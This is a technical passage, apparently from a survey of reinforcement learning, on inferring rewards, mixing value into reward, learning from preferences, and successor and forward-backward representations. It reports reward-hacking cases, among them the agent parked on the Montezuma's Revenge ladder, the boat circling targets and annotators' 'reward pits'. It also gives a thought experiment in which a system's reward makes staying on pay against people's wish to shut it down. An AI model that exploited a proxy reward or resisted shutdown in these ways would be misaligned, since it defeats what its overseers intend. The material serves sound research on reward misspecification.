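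Researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, make this assumption but estimate the agent's reliability from the data. In their experiments, they recovered the preferences of agents that acted suboptimally, then found policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own. However, the Boltzmann assumption treats mistakes as random, and people also make systematic ones.

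*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

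Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They assumed a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks. A neural network learns from those tasks how the person turns rewards into actions, and the observer then uses the network to infer the reward in the remaining tasks. In the other version, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal, and learns how the person plans and what the rewards are together. Either assumption counts against the idea that the person is minimising the opposite reward.

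Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated agents in a grid world. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. They recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

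Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains her choice when combined with the matching belief about who will win.

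If Alice were a program, reading her code might settle what she wants. One version of the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and stays in if it is below half. But this works only if the observer knows that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nothing in a brain is labeled.

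### What if the model of the planner is slightly wrong?

Even a good model of human planning will contain some errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Comparing the reward values directly would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes every value without changing any preference.

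They find that even a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.95. Rewards that differ only by shaping with 0.9 produce the same behaviour, so the observer infers the same reward for all of them. But these rewards are not equivalent for a planner with a γ of 0.95, because shaping with 0.9 equals harmless shaping with 0.95 plus an extra reward of −0.05Φ(s′). The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the extra term can outweigh everything else, and no single inferred reward can be close to all of these rewards. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate find no robustness to a wrong discount factor or to wrong dynamics.

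These results concern the worst case, where the observer has no other information about the reward. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human behavior caused large errors but better models reduced them. A bias can even make the reward easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't show which it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

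### From one reward to a set of possible rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one, and does so for demonstrators who don't act optimally. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set by assuming sparsity, meaning that most rewards are zero, and by making assumptions about the reward's rank, a measure of how simple its structure is. Sparsity alone wouldn't separate the traveller from the clock-watcher, since each has just one nonzero reward.

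A more modest aim is to find a reward that predicts the right behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player, the follower, responds to another's policy. The observer looks for a reward that gives approximately the same best responses as the follower's true reward. In some games even this is impossible, because the error cannot fall below a certain level whatever policy the other player adopts.

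*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same idea to agents whose model of the world is unknown. It examines which actions an agent might take after a change in its environment, given all the world models that fit its past behaviour. A similar calculation works for unknown rewards. Suppose an observer has narrowed the candidates to the traveller and the clock-watcher, both with β = 10, and the lock then changes so that the key no longer fits. Once the agent knows this, the traveller would walk on from Key half the time and the clock-watcher 71% of the time. The observer can't tell which of the two it is watching, but can predict that the agent will walk on at least half the time.

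## What goes wrong when a value estimate is treated as a goal?

An engineer who wants a second agent to pursue the first one's goals might use the first agent's value table as the second agent's reward, without separating reward from value. In the corridor, the traveller walks straight to Goal. A new agent rewarded with the traveller's values would get 0.81 at Start, 0.9 at Key and 1 at Goal, and if it could stand still at Key, it would never leave. Waiting there earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, while walking on earns only 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

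A value already includes future rewards. The traveller uses values only to compare the states it could enter next. An agent that treats values as rewards counts the same future reward again at every step, even if it never receives that reward. A chess program rewarded with the value head's score after each of its moves would earn 45 by holding a position worth 0.9 for 50 moves, but only 1 for checkmate.

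### A mix of reward and value

Few engineers would treat a value estimate as the entire goal, but many rewards contain some value. For example, designers add rewards for useful intermediate steps to speed up learning. In a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues call this mixing of value into reward "conflation" and ask how much of it is needed to cause serious harm.

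They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. The plain sum of future rewards would usually grow forever, so they define value relative to the best possible average, r\*. V\*(s) is the expected sum of r − r\* over all future steps, starting from s and following the best policy. A proxy reward r̂, which the agent maximises in place of the true reward r, conflates reward and value if

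c·r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

for some positive c, some k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k allow for a different unit and zero point, which don't affect the ranking of policies. The degree of conflation is β. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value function.

### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues' example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays put. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

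Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always moves on. A round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a step. (The general formula is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).)

Now suppose a designer gives the instrumental goal a proxy reward of 5 because it leads to the terminal goal. A round then earns a proxy reward of 105, or about 1.03 a step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst any policy could do.

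A much smaller error would have the same effect, because the agent earns more proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal whenever the proxy reward there is above about 0.99. The agent can spend every step at the instrumental goal but at most one step in 102 at the terminal goal, so a point of proxy reward at the instrumental goal counts about a hundred times as much.

The next table sets the value of the common state to 0, because only differences in V\* matter here.

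| State | True reward | Value, V\* | Proxy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

With 5% conflation, staying earns 3.90 a step by the proxy, against 1.02 for moving on. The tipping point is just over 2%.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation β in the example, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy the worst one by the true reward. Their proof requires M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For 1% conflation, that means M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300, though the table shows that much milder conditions can be enough.

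### Which environments are dangerous?

They trace the failure to an environment with two kinds of state. One has a high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. The other has a high value and the agent can visit it often, but its reward is well below average.

Removing either property makes the proxy of 5 harmless. If ε were 1, a round would take three steps and earn 35 per step (105 / 3), so the agent would keep returning to the terminal goal. If the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental goal, it would have to move on.

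Marklund and colleagues imagine both properties in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, a patient practices resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. The therapist can cure each patient only once, because a cured patient stops coming, but it can bring about one-minute successes indefinitely. If its reward includes some credit for one-minute successes, it may never move on to longer exercises. In another of their thought experiments, people want a system to shut down, and its reward includes some credit for steps towards shutting down. The system can keep collecting that credit only if it stays on.

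The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mix of r and V\*. The definition is easy to satisfy in the example because its three adjustable numbers (c, k and β) have to match only three proxy rewards. In a game with millions of states, they would have to match millions of proxy rewards.

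### How preference learning can return values

Human choices often depend on what people expect to happen next. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes the taste and chose them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the standard way of learning a reward from choices. People watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network r̂ then fits their choices on the assumption that

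P(first clip preferred) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂))

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up the rewards within the first and second clips. The formula leaves out whatever happens after the clips end.

Marklund and colleagues ask what this method learns if people do look ahead, and score a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends (the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy). Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state s₀, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The person's scores are r(s₀) + V(s₁) and r(s₀) + V(s₁′), so the choice depends only on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). In the learner's formula it depends only on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). (The proof counts the end state's reward as part of the clip. Otherwise both clips would have the same total and the comparison would carry no information.)

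With unlimited data, the best fit makes the difference in r̂ between any two compared states equal to the difference in their values. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain, r̂ is the value function plus a constant.

In the three-state example, a person choosing between staying at the instrumental goal and moving on would sensibly choose to move on about 88% of the time, because the values differ by 1.97. But the learned reward is 97.06 for the instrumental goal and 99.03 for the terminal goal, and an agent that maximises it stays at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every M above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 here. Moving on to the terminal goal is worthwhile only when M is above 1, so the learned reward fails in nearly every case where the agent should move on.

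Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a blend of reward and value from them. The result also depends on people judging clips exactly as the theorem assumes.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined this method with human demonstrations on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. To test the learned rewards, they also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents' predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed, and they did much worse than agents that had learned with continuing feedback.

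In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could stand on the ladder indefinitely but complete the level only once, so the game has both dangerous properties. (Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes in *Reward Learning* credit this case to Christiano and colleagues, whose experiments didn't include Montezuma's Revenge.) In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him. It sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward for near misses a separate problem from conflation.

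These agents may not have gone wrong for the reason in the theorem. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program made the choices by comparing the game scores within the two clips, ignoring anything that would happen afterward. The choices used to train the frozen models were probably made this way too. However, each choice compared whole clips of 25 steps, so the data didn't show exactly which step had earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues note that agents can exploit badly timed rewards.

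Christiano and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated robots, where a program also made the choices. With 1,400 comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true one. They suggest that the learned reward gave credit to any behaviour that typically comes before high reward. So a learned reward can apparently include some value even when the choices depend on reward alone.

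Human annotators confused means with ends more directly. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but in Pong and Breakout the annotators still favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that need exploration, an annotator preferred clips where the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

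Rewarding a means can also help. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from. Christiano and colleagues' annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the true score.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was no longer updated. While people kept comparing new clips, they could rate bad behavior lower soon after it appeared. Marklund and colleagues doubt that such corrections are enough, because an agent that is no longer rewarded for one means may turn to another.

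### Why progress is safer than position

Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat race in which the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

The simulated cyclist that rode in circles comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). It circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, though Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 30 metres takes the cyclist about 60 metres towards the goal and 60 metres back. If it earns one point for each metre towards the goal and loses none for moving away, each lap earns about 60 points.

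A reward for progress that also penalizes setbacks is an example of potential shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. A reward for position can change them, because an agent can collect it repeatedly by staying where it is.

When people compare clips, they may be judging progress. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet been penalised. In the other, it escapes with a scrape and receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. The paper proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones. Regret predicted real people's choices in a grid world better than the sum of rewards did.

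If people choose this way, the standard method learns the advantage instead of the reward:

A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. At Key, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for walking on and 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 for waiting. These equal the rewards of the clock-watcher, which behaves like the traveller.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that using the exact advantage as a reward always preserves the best policies. No action earns more than 0, so the agent gains nothing by going round in a loop. The agent can also learn faster, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

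This seems to conflict with Marklund and colleagues' theorem, but the two assumptions about people are similar. Without randomness or discounting, a clip's negated regret is its bootstrapped return minus the value of its starting state. Both clips in the theorem start in the same state, so subtracting that value would not change people's choices. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues fit a reward that depends only on the state, which can express how good a state is but not whether an action led to a better one.

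Even when people judge by regret, the learned advantage is only approximate. Adding the same constant to every step's advantage doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the data can't determine that constant. If the learned constant is too high, the agent can again get more reward by waiting at Key forever than by finishing the walk.

Knox and colleagues measured how often this matters in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the difference matched a prediction based on the total reward around the most rewarding loop. When the total was positive, the agent that treated the advantage as a reward never finished, and when it was negative, that agent finished even when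 it should have kept going. Adding comparisons that continued past the end of an episode, where the reward is 0, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Copying a goal into another agent or environment

An exact advantage can still mislead an agent in a new environment. Suppose a fault swaps the two controls at Key, so that "wait" opens the door and "walk on" leaves the agent where it is. "Walk on" still has the advantage of 0, so an agent rewarded with the old advantages would press that control forever. The table compares four rewards an engineer could give the new agent, assuming that the agent knows what the controls do.

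| Reward for the new agent | Original controls | Swapped controls |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | Goes to Goal | Goes to Goal |
| V(s) | Stays at Key | Stays at Key |
| Old advantage of each action | Goes to Goal | Stays at Key |
| r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) for each step taken | Goes to Goal | Goes to Goal |

The formula in the last row rewards progress based on where the agent actually goes, so it works with either set of controls. But the formula includes r, and an engineer who already knows r could copy r instead.

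Testing the copy in the old environment may not reveal a problem. In a corridor where the agent can't stand still, even the agent with V(s) as its reward goes to Goal. It gets stuck only when it can wait.

An engineer who has only the value function could first calculate the reward by inverting the Bellman equation, but if the values contain errors, the calculated reward can still include some value. Suppose a network overestimates the value of Key by 0.06 and underestimates that of Goal by 0.06. The calculated reward is then 0.96 − 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.114 for Key and 0.94 for Goal. An agent with these rewards stays at Key, because waiting there forever is worth 1.14 and going on to Goal is worth 0.96.

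The original agent might also wait at Key if it relied on the same estimates, but it would get no reward for waiting. With α = 1, a single temporal-difference update would lower its estimate for Key to 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, below its estimate for Goal, and it would walk on. The new agent gets 0.114 for every step it waits, so experience gives it no reason to leave.

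## Can knowledge and preference be stored separately?

An engineer who has only a value table must infer the reward from it, and small errors in the table can make the inferred reward badly wrong. A designer can avoid this problem by having the agent store its predictions of what will happen separately from the worth of each outcome, and combine them only when choosing an action.

### Counting visits

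Peter Dayan proposed a scheme of this kind, the successor representation, in 1993. For each state, the agent learns how often it will visit every state from there on, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. An agent that walks straight through the corridor with γ = 0.9 has these counts:

| From | Start | Key | Goal | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
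| Key | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each count in that state's row by the reward of the state being counted, then adds the results. With a reward of 1 at Goal, Start is worth 0.81. If the reward moved to Key, the agent could immediately work out that Start is worth 0.9.

A robot has far too many possible states for such a table. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count features instead, meaning chosen properties of a state. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists how much each one is worth. Putting this into the definition of value gives

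V(s) = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]
= w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]
= w·ψ(s)

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the average. This leaves the successor features, ψ(s), the expected discounted total of each feature.

Take two features in the corridor, "has key" and "at goal". The first is 1 only at Key, because the agent leaves the key in the lock, and the second is 1 only at Goal. Then

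ψ(Start) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.81 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.81)

An agent that cares only about the goal has weights of (0, 1), which give Start a value of 0.81. An agent that cares only about keys has weights of (1, 0), which give Start a value of 0.9 with no new learning. If the lock begins to jam half the time, ψ(Start) changes to (0.9, 0.405) and the weights stay the same.

Successor features satisfy their own Bellman equation, ψ(s) = φ(s) + γE[ψ(s′)], so an agent can learn them with temporal-difference learning. It can learn the weights with an ordinary regression that predicts its rewards from the features φ.

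Barreto and colleagues tested this on a map of four rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal region and could pick up three classes of objects on the way. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four of 12 targets, and it also got better at reaching the other eight. However, the researchers had given it the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so they had decided in advance what a new goal could depend on.

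### The forecast belongs to a policy

The successor features describe what happens under one policy, which was trained for the old weights. For an agent that cares only about keys, the value of 0.9 is correct if the agent keeps walking to Goal, but it can do much better if it can wait at Key.

Choosing again at every step fixes this case. With weights of (1, 0), the old forecasts give a value of 1 for walking on from Key and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for waiting one step first. So the agent waits, faces the same comparison again and never leaves. Staying at Key forever has a true value of 10.

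But suppose Start also has a side door to an empty hall, with a jewel in the room beyond, and the new weights reward only the jewel. The old policy would turn round in the hall and head back towards Goal, so the forecast for entering the hall contains no jewels. Both actions at Start look worthless, and the agent has no reason to go in, although fetching the jewel would be worth 0.81. (Leela Chess Zero's outcome probabilities have the same weakness, since they forecast games in the old style of play.)

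Barreto and colleagues deal with this by keeping a library of policies, each with its own successor features. For a new w, the agent checks every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of w·ψᵢ(s,a)

Generalised policy improvement chooses actions using ψᵢ(s,a), the forecast for taking action a in state s and then following policy i. If the library held a policy trained to reach a window in the jewel room, its forecast would show that it passes the jewel, and the agent would go through the side door.

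If every value estimate is within ε of the true value, the new policy's value in any state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better because it can follow different stored policies in different states.

That guarantee compares the agent only with its own library. Barreto and colleagues also bound its distance from the best possible policy:

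loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest trained weights + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, exact estimates and a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 2. In a world like the original corridor, where no state is worth more than 1, that rules out nothing.

A library of policies can also be useless for a new task even when weighted sums of its training rewards can express the new task's reward. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) imagine training an agent only on tasks that penalise picking up objects. The best policy for all of them is to stand still. Weighted sums of these penalties can express a reward for picking up any object, but the library contains only policies that stand still, so it has no information about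 how to fetch one.

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that generalised policy improvement is optimal for every w if the library contains a best policy for every w. The paper's algorithm builds such a library by training each new policy on a w where the best stored policy changes from one to another, because the library's largest shortfall from optimal performance always lies at one of these points. In a game where a submarine trades treasure against time, three trained policies let the agent reproduce all the policies in the complete set. The method considers only non-negative weights, so a dislike of keys would need its own feature.

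### Reading the weights

In an agent like this, w steers behaviour, but the weights can't be read as preferences without knowing the features. Suppose the corridor agent uses "at key or goal" and "has key" as its two features. A reward of 1 at Goal and 0 elsewhere then requires weights of (1, −1), since the second feature has to cancel the first at Key. ψ(Start) becomes (1.71, 0.9), and the value is still 1.71 − 0.9 = 0.81. The agent behaves exactly as before and is indifferent to keys, even though its weight for "has key" is −1.

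Any invertible linear change to the features, with a compensating change to the weights, leaves all rewards and values the same. The individual weights therefore can't be interpreted on their own, but an observer who can calculate a state's features can recover its reward r(s) by taking their dot product with the weights.

Learned features make the weights even harder to interpret. In the four-room test, agents that learned their own features seemed to reach good performance sooner than one given the object classes directly. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active over most of the map. A weight on such a feature does not represent a preference for one class of object.

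There are also goals that no weights can express. Both of the original corridor features are 0 at Start, so no weights can give the agent a positive reward there. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out a similar problem in a maze when the features are the agent's coordinates x and y. Every reward then has the form ax + by, which can make the agent go as far as possible in some direction but cannot make it stop in the middle.

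Some sets of goals need only a few features. On a ring of n positions, the two features cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n) are enough to send an agent to any position g. The weights cos(2πg/n) and sin(2πg/n) give a reward of cos(2π(s − g)/n), which is highest at g and falls off on both sides.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues prove that performance degrades gradually when the features cannot express a task's reward exactly. Their bound on the loss grows with the gap between that reward and the closest one the features can express. They tested this in a 3D room with four kinds of objects, where the agent saw only camera images. One set of training tasks could not express different rewards for two of the kinds. The agent did worse on some tasks that rewarded those two kinds differently, but usually not by much.

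### Separate values for separate rewards

In reward decomposition, a designer who already has several reward terms can skip the search for features and learn one value function for each term. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues note that using rewards as features turns the successor features into a list of ordinary Q-functions. Alegre and colleagues show that the same list appears in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has to balance several rewards.

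It can resolve some of the ambiguity in a plain value table. If holding the key is worth 0.1 and reaching the goal is worth 1, Key and Goal both have a total value of 1. Separate values show the difference:

| State | Value from key reward | Value from goal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Key | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All the parts have to describe the same policy. If the agent could wait at Key and each part were computed for the policy that maximizes its own reward, the key part would be the value of waiting forever, 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and the goal part would be 0.9. The sum would be 1.9, although no policy is worth more than 1. The split also follows the reward terms that the designer wrote down, so if one term already mixes a means with an end, its value function will too.

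### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations aim at any reward in a given environment, without a designer's list of features. They learn two functions together. The backward function B(s′) describes a state as a destination, and the forward function F(s,a,z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Both give lists of d numbers, and training adjusts them until

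expected discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. None of this requires a reward. When a user supplies one, the agent calculates

z = average over the training data of r(s)B(s)

and always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z, which is its estimate of the Q-value. A state with a high reward pulls z towards its own B.

This deals with the jewel problem by learning a different policy for every z. Under the policy for jewels, the agent doesn't turn round in the hall, and F already predicts where that policy leads. But F now needs the goal as an input, because where the agent ends up depends on which goal it is pursuing. The agent's knowledge is therefore no longer a single store that works for every preference.

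According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward representations can in theory express any reward, while successor features are limited to their chosen features. But Touati and colleagues note that in continuous spaces, an exact solution needs infinitely many numbers. If B has a finite number of outputs, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of those outputs. Two rewards that differ only in ways B doesn't capture produce the same z, so the agent can't tell them apart.

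The individual numbers in z have no fixed meaning either. Training determines only the product of F and B, so one can grow while the other shrinks. Touati and colleagues add a term that fixes the scale of B, but rotating F, B and z together still leaves their products unchanged.

Agents trained without rewards on recorded movements in a maze and of three simulated walking bodies. They were then tested on 13 tasks, such as running, jumping or reaching a point. They averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm, trained on the same recordings with each task's reward, and 85% on the best set of recordings. The best of ten successor-feature methods averaged 74%. All the environments were deterministic, and the tasks were small.

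Other papers identify goals that the method handles badly. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that the agent treats the reward it is given as fully known, so it cannot account for uncertainty about what the user wants. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that are not sums of rewards. For some of these, the best policy has to randomize its actions, and the standard method may fail to find it.

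### Humanoids that take a reward at run time

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method up to a whole simulated human body, controlled by a model called Meta Motivo. The model practised in a simulator, with about 29 hours of recorded human movement to imitate. Given 45 rewards for different movements after training, it averaged 61% of the score of TD3 agents trained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version reached 72%. For each reward, it took about 12 seconds to compute z and run a 300-step episode. A planner that searched with a perfect simulator scored about 18% higher than the smaller version but took at least half an hour per episode.

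Meta Motivo did badly on movements unlike the recordings it was trained on, such as movements on the ground, and it sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It senses only its own body, so it cannot find its way around, handle objects, or optimize for rewards that depend on the outside world.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot followed rewards for walking at a given speed, raising its arms, sitting and crouching. Because z is an average weighted by reward, adding two rewards adds their z's. Adding the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms made the robot do both at once.

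Turning a reward into z was the least reliable step. In simulation, the version built for the robot scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information and unvarying physics, but only 2% lower on copying movements and 11% lower on reaching poses. The system estimates z from a random sample of states, so the same reward can produce different behaviour each time. For one walking reward, a few attempts scored very poorly. Li, Luo and colleagues suspect that the varied physics used in training makes small samples less reliable.

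In both systems, z determines only part of what the agent pursues. Meta Motivo's training also rewarded human-like movement, whatever the task. Fifty human judges compared it with TD3 on the reward tasks. They found that the two did the tasks about equally often, despite TD3's higher scores, but rated Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Many rewards don't specify how to move, so the agent's built-in preference for human-like movement shapes how it does the task.

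BFM-Zero has three value functions, one for the user's reward, one for human-like style and one for penalties such as straining a joint. Its policy learns to maximise their weighted sum:

F(s,a,z)·z + λ₁Q_style(s,a,z) + λ₂Q_safety(s,a,z)

The user chooses z, but the researchers fixed λ₁ and λ₂ before training, so calculating the reward from z alone would miss the other two terms. A developer can inspect all three value functions separately, but the robot acts through a single policy network trained on their sum. Removing the preference for human-like movement would require retraining that network.

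## Do agents that take their goal as an input have a separable goal?

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero can turn a user's reward into z, the list of numbers that steers their policy. A goal-conditioned agent takes a description of the goal directly, such as the coordinates of a place to reach, and uses one network for every goal. Putting the goal in the input may not fully separate it from the knowledge in the network, because the network must also learn how to use the input, and it can learn tendencies that persist whatever the input is.

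### One value function for many goals

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained networks to estimate V(s,g), the value of state s to an agent pursuing goal g. In most of their experiments, a goal is a state. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, and the run then ends, so V(s,g) is the chance of reaching g, discounted for delay. A successor representation also stores a forecast for every pair of states, but all its forecasts assume the same fixed policy, while V(s,g) assumes that the agent is trying to reach g.

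One network turns the state into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and a simple formula such as the dot product combines the two lists into a value. The networks can learn from a version of Q-learning:

Q(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,g) + α [ r_g + γ_g max Q(s′,a′,g) ]

Here r_g is 1 if the step reaches g and 0 otherwise, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ_g drops to 0 once the agent reaches g. One recorded step can update the values for many goals because the goal changes the reward but not the dynamics. In the corridor, the step from Start to Key earns a reward of 1 if g is Key and 0 if g is Goal.

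In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Schaul and colleagues made eating each of 150 pellets a separate goal. They trained the shared network on value functions for 29 pellets, and its values for five other pellets resembled those that separate learners had found. A harder test used a grid of four rooms, with training goals in three and test goals in the fourth. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the best policy scores 100%, the agent scored 24%. It had learned something about reaching places in general, but it was far from able to pursue every goal a user might enter.

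### Relabelling failures as successes

If a goal is hard to reach, a learner may never see a reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by flipping switches at random will almost never get anything but −1.

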